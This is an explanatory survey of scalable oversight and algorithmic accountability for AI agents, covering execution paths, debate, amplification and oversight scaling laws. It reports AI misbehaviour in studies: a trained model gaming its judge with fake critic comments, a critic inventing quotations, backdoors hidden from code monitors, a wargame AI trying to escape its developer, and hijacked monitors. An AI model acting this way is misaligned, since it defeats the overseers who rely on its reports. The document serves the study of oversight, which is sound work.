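# Scalable oversight and algorithmic accountability in the governance of AI agents

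## What oversight and accountability mean when an AI agent acts

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided, because it is too difficult, too fast or too large in volume. It began as a technical problem in training machine-learning systems. Algorithmic accountability is the obligation of those who build or use an automated system to explain and answer for what it does, and to face consequences if their answer is inadequate. The idea began among journalists, lawyers and computer scientists who worried about automated decisions in government and business. AI agents, which act over many steps with little supervision, raise both problems in the same task.

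### The agent and its path

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions, through tools such as databases and email, to complete a task. The person or organisation on whose behalf it acts is its principal. The model picks each action in light of what the earlier ones returned, so nobody writes the sequence down beforehand, and two runs of the same task can differ. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the ordered record of these steps an execution path. A path of $n$ steps is the list

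$$P = (s_1, \ldots, s_n)$$

in which every entry records three things: what kind of step it was, what data went in and what came out. A step can be a call to the language model, whose output varies from run to run, or a call to an outside tool under a fixed format. It can also be a delegation to another agent, which then produces a path of its own. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths range from a handful of steps to thousands.

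Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that prepares a quarterly report. It reads customer records, queries financial databases, fetches competitors' data from the web, draws charts and emails the result. Suppose one database holds confidential data about a pending deal, and the email goes outside the company. The agent has permission to read the database and to send email, so neither step breaks an access rule, but doing one after the other causes a breach. A reviewer who recognised the deal in the email could stop it without knowing what the agent had done earlier, so Kaptein and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that inspecting either step alone would never reveal the breach. But if the email contained only a revenue forecast that the deal data had changed, the reviewer would need to know what the agent had read.

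That reviewer is one possible overseer, a person or system that checks an agent's work and can correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) places the overseer in a separate layer around the task, where it monitors the task and can intervene, and allows for further layers that oversee the overseer. In the quarterly-report case, the overseer could be an employee who reads the email before it goes out, a program that scans it, or a security team that reads the logs the next morning.

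### Two research agendas

The phrase "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered human evaluators who are competent to judge an AI system's work but short of time. Their example was an office-cleaning robot. Its designers care about something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. Designers therefore rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy those by covering up the mess. Amodei and colleagues looked for ways to make better use of limited oversight. One was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the robot sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but the designers judge it on all of them.

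By 2022 the concern had shifted to supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires, which is the problem defined in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). More inspection time does not help an evaluator who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. To study this problem before such systems existed, Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, ask non-experts to get reliable answers out of the model, and bring in experts only at the end to score the result. A first, simplified trial used answer keys in place of experts. People who chatted with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points.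 The trial covered 100 questions on each of two tasks and used results from four participants per task, so it is better evidence that the experiment can be run than that the oversight works. The paper also listed more ambitious techniques to test, including debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

Later authors often read the second meaning back into the 2016 paper. Both *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cite it for the question of how to supervise systems more capable than their evaluators. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) shows the meaning changing. It treats scalable oversight as a matter of data efficiency and human effort for ordinary systems, and as a matter of safety for systems clever enough to deceive their designers. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both sources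 of difficulty, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what the evaluator has to judge.

The older meaning has become pressing again for agents. A person can easily read one quarterly report, but reading every report, query and email that a company's agents produce may be impossible. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. Their evidence is that code output rose in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line fell. Extending that to office work is an inference, though a reasonable one. Bodkin et al. also know of no documented case in which a company training the most advanced models uses scalable oversight protocols in production.

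Algorithmic accountability started from a different complaint, that software was already making decisions about people who could not question them. Nicholas Diakopoulos's *Algorithmic Accountability* (Tow Center, 2014), written for journalists, draws on cases from both public bodies and companies. New York City's education department used a formula to rank about 15 per cent of its teachers. News organisations obtained the scores through a freedom-of-information request, and analysis found a correlation of only 24 per cent between the same teacher's scores across different pupils or classes. Outsiders could not examine the criteria behind the scores. YouTube's copyright filter could remove a video without a lawyer considering whether the use was fair. Diakopoulos doubted that disclosure alone would fix these problems, since companies guard trade secrets and people game rules once they know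 them. He proposed that reporters work out how such systems behave by comparing their inputs with their outputs.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that courts and legislatures designed their accountability tools for human decision-makers, and that demanding source code is a poor substitute. In machine learning, the code shows only the learning method, while the rule that decides a case emerges from the data. Even someone who has read the rule may not know whether it was applied in their own case. Kroll and colleagues wanted designers to build systems that can prove "procedural regularity", meaning that the same announced rules governed every decision, and that leave evidence for a later reviewer to verify. They conceded that a consistent procedure can still carry out a bad policy.

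This standard fits agents less well. A loan-scoring program applies one procedure to every applicant, while an agent may take different steps to produce the same report each quarter. The agent complied with the organisation's access rules, so proof that the organisation applied those rules consistently would not explain how the deal data leaked. An explanation has to include the steps the agent took.

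### Supervising an action and answering for it

Policy documents often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them by timing and level. Control acts on the operation itself, before or during it, through measures such as a programmed limit, a sandbox, or a person who must approve a payment. Oversight either sits at the level of policy and governance or comes after the fact, as with an audit or an incident review. An alert about unusual activity is oversight, but it prevents nothing unless someone can then intervene, so all preventive oversight depends on some form of control.

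In these terms, the employee who must approve the email exercises control. The security team that reads the logs the next morning exercises oversight, because it can discover the leak and tighten the agent's permissions but cannot get the email back. The distinction depends on where an organisation draws the boundaries of its systems. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a human inspector at the end of an automated production line, who is either a control inside the line or an overseer outside it, and they ask organisations to document which they mean. Their terms also differ from those in the technical literature, since they class training with human feedback, a basis for many scalable oversight methods, as control.

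Control and oversight do not settle who must answer for an agent's action. Manheim and Homewood say that their requirements make oversight meaningful but do not assure accountability. Suppose that a contractor's employee reviews the quarterly report before it goes out, finds nothing odd and approves it. When the client whose deal has leaked asks for an explanation, nobody is answerable, even though someone oversaw the action. The reviewer never saw that the agent had read the database. The employee who requested the report did not ask for it to leave the company. The firm that built the agent blames its customer's settings, and the developer of the underlying model blames that firm.

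Someone can also be accountable for an action that nobody oversaw. If company policy makes the finance director responsible for everything the agent sends, and the agent runs at night with no approval gate (a point at which an action waits until a person or an automated reviewer allows it), the director must answer to the client for an email that no one looked at. Manheim and Homewood count liability as a remedial kind of oversight, so the more precise claim is that nobody oversaw the action as it happened. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI research, under which whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI performed. They add that approval without comprehension is meaningless. A director who never saw the steps the agent took could accept the blame and still be unable to explain what happened.

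Oversight and accountability are separable, but they affect each other. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. Accountability also depends on oversight, because anyone who has to explain the leak needs a record that somebody arranged to keep while the agent was working.

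### Why agents join the two problems

The number of steps is part of the reason. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, points out that rare errors compound over a long sequence. If each step of a 100-step task has a 99 per cent chance of going right, and errors are independent, the whole task runs without error only about 37 per cent of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Real errors are not independent and agents can recover from some of them, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, an overseer has far more to check than the final answer, and whoever must account for a failure may find its cause many steps before the visible harm.

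When a model acts through tools, its mistakes have real-world effects, and an agent chooses its tools while it runs. Forbidding particular actions gives limited protection because, as Shavit and colleagues observed, an agent barred from an action could send a permitted email that persuades a person to take it instead. Rules that depend on earlier steps need a policy engine, which is software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against the organisation's rules.

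Delegation spreads one action across several agents and often several teams. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial institution that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. The advisory agent reads pending deal data and hands a task to the trading agent, whose reply may contain related information. Neither agent has broken a rule on its own, so an overseer who watches only one path finds nothing wrong, and the team in charge of each agent can truthfully report compliance. The case is a thought experiment in a conceptual paper, so it does not show how often such breaches occur in practice.

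Oversight and accountability are most closely linked when an action has irreversible effects. Manheim and Homewood note that review after the fact corrects a failure only where someone can reverse the action or repair its consequences, as when a bank catches a fraudulent transfer in time to undo it. A company cannot undo a leak of confidential data. The overseer has to intervene before such an action happens, because afterwards mostly accountability remains, in the form of explanation, compensation, and changes that make a repeat less likely.

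### OpenAI's practices of 2023

Shavit and colleagues made an early attempt to turn these ideas into operating practice. They treated being an agent as a matter of degree, based on how far a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. They also named three parties: the model developer, who trains the model; the system deployer, who builds and runs the product around it; and the user, who starts a particular agent and gives it its goals. The same company may fill more than one role.

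Shavit and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate spending, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. Each can therefore blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose, as a minimum, that at least one human entity (a person, company or other legal body) should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Agreed practices would then help to identify who had failed to follow them. They propose seven such practices and list unresolved questions about each.

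| Practice | What it involves | A question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability | Testing the agent on subtasks, then on whole tasks in conditions close to real use | How much testing is enough? |
| Limiting actions and requiring approval | A person authorises high-stakes actions; some actions stay off limits | How can reviewers avoid becoming a rubber stamp? |
| Setting default behaviour | The agent asks when goals are unclear and prefers the least disruptive course | How do developer and deployer divide responsibility for the defaults? |
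| Legibility | The user can see a ledger of actions and the model's written reasoning | How can that reasoning be made faithful to what drove the action? |
| Automatic monitoring | A second AI system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions | How can a deployer verify the monitor, especially if the agent is more capable? |
| Attributability | Each agent carries an identifier that leads back to its principal | How can others verify the identifier? |
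| Interruptibility | The user can halt the agent and any agents it has started | Who is responsible if nobody can stop a harmful agent? |

Several of these practices depend on one another. Approval becomes less meaningful as requests multiply, which pushes deployers towards automatic monitoring. But a malicious instruction that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor that reads it, in which case no one learns of the incident. Written reasoning may be unreliable evidence for both overseers and investigators, since Shavit and colleagues cited early findings that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write out.

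Shavit and colleagues offered the seven practices as building blocks for later standards and said that these would not fully mitigate the risks of even the systems then in use. None of the practices covers securing agents against attackers. The researchers also made no strong recommendations on how to allocate accountability, which they expected to vary with context. For an agent that makes medical diagnoses, more responsibility might fall on the doctor who uses it in a hospital, or on the app's developer if the product is a consumer tool. By the same reasoning, a finance department that connects its own agent to a restricted database would bear more of the blame for the leaked deal than a small firm that bought a finished reporting product. The minimum condition guarantees that the client can hold someone to account, but it does not specify which party.

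## Judging work the overseer cannot check alone

A manager who receives an agent's quarterly report has to accept or reject it, often without time to redo the work. Researchers study a simplified version of this decision. A stronger system gives an answer $a$ to a question $x$, and a judge $J$, who may be a person or a weaker model, accepts or rejects it. The judge also sees a transcript $h$ of whatever arguments or evidence the procedure produces. A reliable procedure meets two conditions:

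$$\Pr[J(x,a,h)=\text{accept} \mid a \text{ is wrong}] \le \delta$$

$$\Pr[J(x,a,h)=\text{accept} \mid a \text{ is right}] \ge 1-\gamma$$

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies two bounds to a person reviewing a model's claim. Soundness limits how often the reviewer accepts a wrong claim, whatever strategy the system follows. Completeness limits how often the reviewer rejects a correct claim, but only when the system answers honestly. Either bound is easy to meet alone, by rejecting every claim or by accepting every claim. Most experiments report a weaker measure, the share of correct verdicts on a set of test questions. A high share does not rule out that a deceptive system could find questions on which it always misleads the reviewer.

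### Splitting the task, or learning from flawed labels

One approach is to split a hard question until every piece is easy. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called their version iterated amplification. It starts with a person and a model $M_0$ that can answer only simple questions. The person divides a harder question into simple ones, puts those to the model and combines the replies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes this combination of person and model as $\text{Amp}(M_0)$. Developers then train a new model to imitate the combined answers, and the cycle repeats:

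$$M_{k+1} \approx \text{Amp}(M_k)$$

Suppose a company wants the total of 1,024 invoice lines, and $M_0$ can only read out a single line. A person using $M_0$ can add two lines, so $M_1$ learns to total two lines, $M_2$ learns to total four, and $M_{10}$ can total all 1,024, although nobody ever adds more than two numbers. The method requires a supply of questions and a person who can split them and combine the results. It produces a model that answers the whole question directly, and the developers never need an external score of its correctness. Christiano and colleagues reported that the method learned complex behaviour efficiently, though only in algorithmic environments.

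Amplification assumes that the question can be split into pieces a person can handle, and that each model imitates its teacher closely enough that errors don't build up. Splitting the question can itself cause mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recount a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

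In weak-to-strong training, the overseer's labels are expected to contain mistakes. A weak model labels the examples, and developers train a stronger model on those labels, hoping it will outperform its teacher. This can work if the stronger model already has the relevant ability from earlier training, because flawed labels can then be enough to show it which task to perform. It can fail if the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, because the student may learn the pattern too. Burns and colleagues tested the idea on language models, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites their work as showing that it is viable in principle. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak supervisors token by token and reports gains on data both like and unlike the training set. Even when weak-to-strong training produces a better model, it gives the overseer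 no way to check a particular answer.

### A debate over 1,024 invoice lines

In debate, the AI systems themselves break the question into parts. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two systems see the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers use the verdicts to train both debaters, and can afterwards take the trained system's answer without running a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regarded whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

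Suppose the 1,024 invoice lines really add up to £482,310, and the first debater, Alice, claims £482,810. The second, Bob, disputes it. Alice must now give a total for each half. She says £241,050 for lines 1 to 512 and £241,760 for the rest, and the judge confirms that the two figures add up to her claim. Since her total is false, at least one of the two figures must be false. Bob has worked out that the second half comes to £241,260, so he disputes that one.

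The disputed part is now 512 lines, and Alice must split it again. Each round halves it, so after ten rounds in total a single line remains ($1{,}024 / 2^{10} = 1$). Alice says that line 731 is £620. The judge looks at the invoice, finds £120 and decides for Bob. In all, the judge has done ten additions and looked up one line. Spreading the false £500 over many lines would not have helped Alice, because Bob needs to follow only one of them. If Alice had told the truth throughout, any half Bob picked would have led to a correct line.

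The opponent reduces the judge's work to eleven checks. An auditor who sampled lines at random would have to read 973 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding a single false one. But Bob has to know the true total of each half, and the judge needs an invoice that neither debater can alter. The judge must also avoid mistakes. If each check has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all eleven are right is only about 80 per cent ($0.98^{11} \approx 0.80$). Zhang and colleagues include such mistakes in their model, in which every extra check protects against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

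### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues used a similar halving argument to count prime numbers, as an illustration of a general result. They replaced the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If the program answers questions $q$ unaided, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a stronger system proposes a solution $x$ and the program only checks it, the pair can solve the problems in NP. A debate with two statements adds an opponent who looks for a rebuttal $y$, and Alice wins if

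$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1$$

In words, Alice can make some statement that holds up against every possible reply. More turns add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play leads to the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because, by a standard theorem, each PSPACE problem can be written as a formula with alternating quantifiers. Alice chooses the values for every "there is", and Bob chooses them for every "for all".

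A debate can settle such large questions because it follows only one branch of the argument. Forty rounds of halving would settle a dispute over about a trillion invoice lines. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who applies $H$ without error. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy, and did not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. In their small experiment, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, and with six pixels visible the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

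### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the invoice dispute, Bob could always tell which half was false. The obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, arises when he cannot. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for anyone to settle. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but Bob loses because he cannot say which subclaim is wrong. The strategy takes Alice little effort, while exposing it could take Bob an infeasible amount of computation. It also emerged unprompted in Barnes's experiments. A judge cannot simply reject every argument of this kind, because some of them are sound.

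*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the computing time of the honest debater as well as the judge's, and gives protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer still has the higher expected payoff. The drawback, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. A system defending a large software change would have to document how and why every piece of code works. The judge still reads only a fraction of this, but the debaters can no longer save work by expanding only the disputed part.

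Brown-Cohen and colleagues restored that efficiency with prover-estimator debate, in which Alice still splits the claim into subclaims but Bob assigns each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find an error, Bob wins. Obfuscation therefore no longer helps Alice, because she has to find a flaw in Bob's estimates and he no longer has to find one in her argument.

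This rule can defeat a false claim, but it can also make a true one hard to defend. Suppose Alice rests a claim on 100 subclaims that must all be true, but exactly one is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 99 per cent. None of his figures is unreasonable, so Alice has nothing to challenge, and her false claim fails. If all 100 subclaims are true, Bob can give the same estimates. Each is then wrong by only one percentage point, so Alice has little to challenge even though she is right. The protocol guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion. Software tests that overlap enough that no single test is decisive would provide this kind of stability.

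The protection against false claims does not depend on stability. An honest Bob wins on average with computing effort comparable to Alice's, and correct but delicate arguments lose along with the false ones. A July 2026 revision reports that three authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by the way the preprint defined stability.

Other theoretical work looks for different ways to make oversight more efficient. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that has to prove its claim to the verifier. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how much human judgement a debate uses. Both analyses treat the human's answers as correct by definition, so experiments are needed to show how real judges behave.

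### When a critic helps the judge

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit on several kinds of task where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The contrast suggested that some of debate's apparent benefit came from debaters giving the judge evidence the judge could not see.

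Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, while a critic, which was free to agree, gave its own view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge gains little by approving everything.

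| Debater and judge | Task | Share each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
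| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

On the code problems, the difference in problem-solving ability does not explain which pairs benefited, since it was smallest in the pair that benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that a better predictor was whether the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones more accurately than the judge could alone. The judge also had to use the criticism. In the pairs that benefited, judges nearly always worked through the critic's objection themselves. In the other two, judges checked less when a critic was present. The checking rate for gpt-oss-20B fell from 67–82 per cent to 16–31 per cent, and it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing it. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

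The benefit was mostly that judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. Almost all of this benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. If this holds more widely, an organisation that wants a single verdict could use one independent critique and skip the debate.

### Cooperation and weak judges

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, suspected that the problem with debate was that it rewards persuasion. In their protocol, two models look for the premise or step that causes their disagreement, and after each exchange either may adopt the other's answer. They tested it on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. Weak judges chose correctly 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2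 per cent after a standard debate.

With one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers also varied the strength of the judge. The cooperative protocol beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. The researchers attribute this to stronger judges being able to learn from a debate between two positions, while weak judges do better with an agreed conclusion.

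The full results are less encouraging for oversight than the headline figure. The two models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge almost always adopted their shared answer. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, more often than the protocol was, although a judge would not know in advance which model was better. When the judge saw two independent opinions with no interaction between the models, accuracy was 57.0 per cent, which was also higher than with the debates. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are broadly honest. If both models agreed on a falsehood, a judge who followed their consensus would offer no protection.

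### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts with a false belief. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for the statements in each pair. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited 507 people across five conditions, and about half of the participants began with the wrong general belief about their topic.

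In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy condition, where one model argued for an assigned answer, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. When the researchers pooled several people's verdicts after the debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These improvements are real, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. The researchers also wrote the statements, and no domain experts verified them.

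Models judging the same debates gave inconsistent results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed significance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. These results count against assuming that a method that helps people will work as well when a cheaper model does the judging. They do not show that people are better judges in general, because the larger models could probably already answer many of the questions, which left them little room to improve.

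### Debate as a training signal

All three experiments used debate to label answers from finished models. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate for training, where the systems can adapt to the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate in training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model's verdict serves as the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

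The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the outcome. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its solutions began to include comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of solutions contained them.

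With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the model did not lose its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered a little under half of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The stability matters more than the two-point gain. Without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method whose accuracy does not fall afterward.

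The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs with no word limit, it wrote at length and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. A rebuttal from the solver improved the results with the weaker judge, whereas rebuttals had added nothing in the single-verdict tests by Elasky and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to hacking of the judge by default unless developers restrict the players, which weakens the hope that competition alone will favour the truth.

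### From answers to actions

For systems that act instead of answering questions, Irving and colleagues suggested one debate per action during training, so a path of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 debates. They expected a trained predictor to replace the human judge in most of them. Once deployed, the agent would act without any debate, so its overseer would have to rely on what the agent learned in training unless someone also ran a critic on its actions.

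A critic could help the overseer find the leak in the quarterly-report example. A path of 1,000 steps contains 499,500 pairs of steps, and any of them could be a harmful combination. The overseer cannot examine them all, but could check a critic's claim that the agent read the deal database at step 14 and used the figures in the email at step 212. If the critic reports nothing, the overseer learns something only if the critic could have found such a pair.

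Checking the claim also requires a record that neither the agent nor the critic can alter, just as the judge needed the original invoice. Irving and colleagues described a debate that repeatedly halves a sequence of steps until one disputed step remains, but this works only for processes that give the same result on every run. An agent's runs can differ, so an investigator needs the saved steps, which are often missing. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research tasks. They found that 83 per cent released their code, but only 38 per cent released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

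A judge can check whether an invoice line is £120, but looking up a fact does not settle every dispute about an agent. Whether an agent should have sent an email, for example, may depend on what its principal would have wanted. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective domains. The experiments described here used mathematics, programming puzzles, factual statements and exam questions, and none tested a judge on a long sequence of actions with lasting effects.

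### Whether any frontier laboratory uses these protocols

Bodkin and colleagues stated in October 2026 that there was no documented case of scalable oversight protocols in production. The published experiments on debate and amplification are consistent with that statement. The work at Google DeepMind comes closest to a counterexample, because it applied debate to a large, commercial-class model with full reinforcement learning. But Kenton and colleagues describe a research experiment on mathematics, call it an early step, and do not claim that any released product was trained with debate.

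The claim is harder to defend if "scalable oversight" covers any use of AI to supervise AI. Jiang and colleagues list Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects itself against written principles, as an approach to oversight. Elasky and colleagues report that developers already rely substantially on language models' ratings when training for tasks with no clear right answer. Bodkin and colleagues themselves quote an OpenAI researcher who has one model read another's output because people no longer can. These practices use an AI system as the overseer without the opposing debater or the recursive splitting that the theory relies on.

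The statement also covers only what laboratories have documented. They publish little about how they train their commercial models, and even the debate experiment used a proprietary algorithm and dataset. A laboratory could be using debate privately, but outsiders would have no evidence of how well it worked.

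## How oversight holds up as the overseen system grows stronger

Most debate experiments pair a judge with a somewhat stronger debater and measure how often the judge is right. A company that moves its reporting agent to a better model every few months also needs to know how quickly the judge's accuracy falls as the capability gap between the overseen system and its overseer widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate this. It treats oversight as a game that either the overseer or the overseen system wins, gives both players ratings, and measures how the ratings change as models become more capable.

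### Ratings for both sides

The ratings come from the Elo system used in chess. If the overseer has rating $E_o$ and the overseen system has rating $E_s$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_s - E_o)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. *The Token Games* (2026), which rates language models through puzzle duels, converts rating gaps into win rates: a player 100 points ahead wins about 64 per cent of games, and one 400 points ahead wins about 91 per cent. An overseer rated 400 points below the system it oversees therefore wins about 9 per cent of games.

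Engels and colleagues separate general ability from skill at a particular task. For general ability they use a model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. For each oversight game they then fit two more ratings per model, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the overseen system. They expect the task rating $E$ to depend on the general rating $g$ like this:

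$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model with a general rating below $g_1$ cannot do the task at all, and one above $g_2$ already does it as well as possible. Between these thresholds, each additional general point adds $\alpha$ task points, so if $\alpha$ is 0.5, a gain of 100 general points adds 50 task points. Ratings in a simple counting game with a known best strategy roughly followed this pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

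### Four oversight games

The researchers then ran four games that stand in for real oversight. Mafia is a party game in which a group tries to identify a hidden enemy by talking. In debate, a judge oversees the debaters. In backdoor code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program. The wargame is a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from its developer while a monitor tries to stop it.

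| Game | Overseen side, as general ability rises | Overseer, as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Roughly flat | Improves | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Improves | Improves faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Improves | Improves more slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Roughly flat | Improves | 9.4% |

The last column gives the estimated chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 general points above the first overseer, with the best number of intermediate overseers. Even the debate figure is poor, since a judge who tossed a coin would win half of all single debates. The wargame's trend favours the overseer, but its estimate is the lowest because the overseer starts so far behind.

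In the backdoor setting, stronger models succeeded more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor was no more likely to escape detection if a stronger model had written it. The relationship between deception and ability may differ in other settings. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), on negotiations between unequal models, cites evidence that deception intensifies as the capability gap grows.

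In a test closer to agents' daily work, *FormalJudge* (2026) paired four sizes of judge with four sizes of agent, all from the Qwen-2.5 family, using 200 deceptive and 200 non-deceptive execution paths for each agent size. The language-model judges became substantially less accurate as the agents grew more capable, and asking them to reason step by step did not reliably help. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when the judge model only extracted simple facts from the path and a logic program drew the conclusion.

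### Adding levels of oversight

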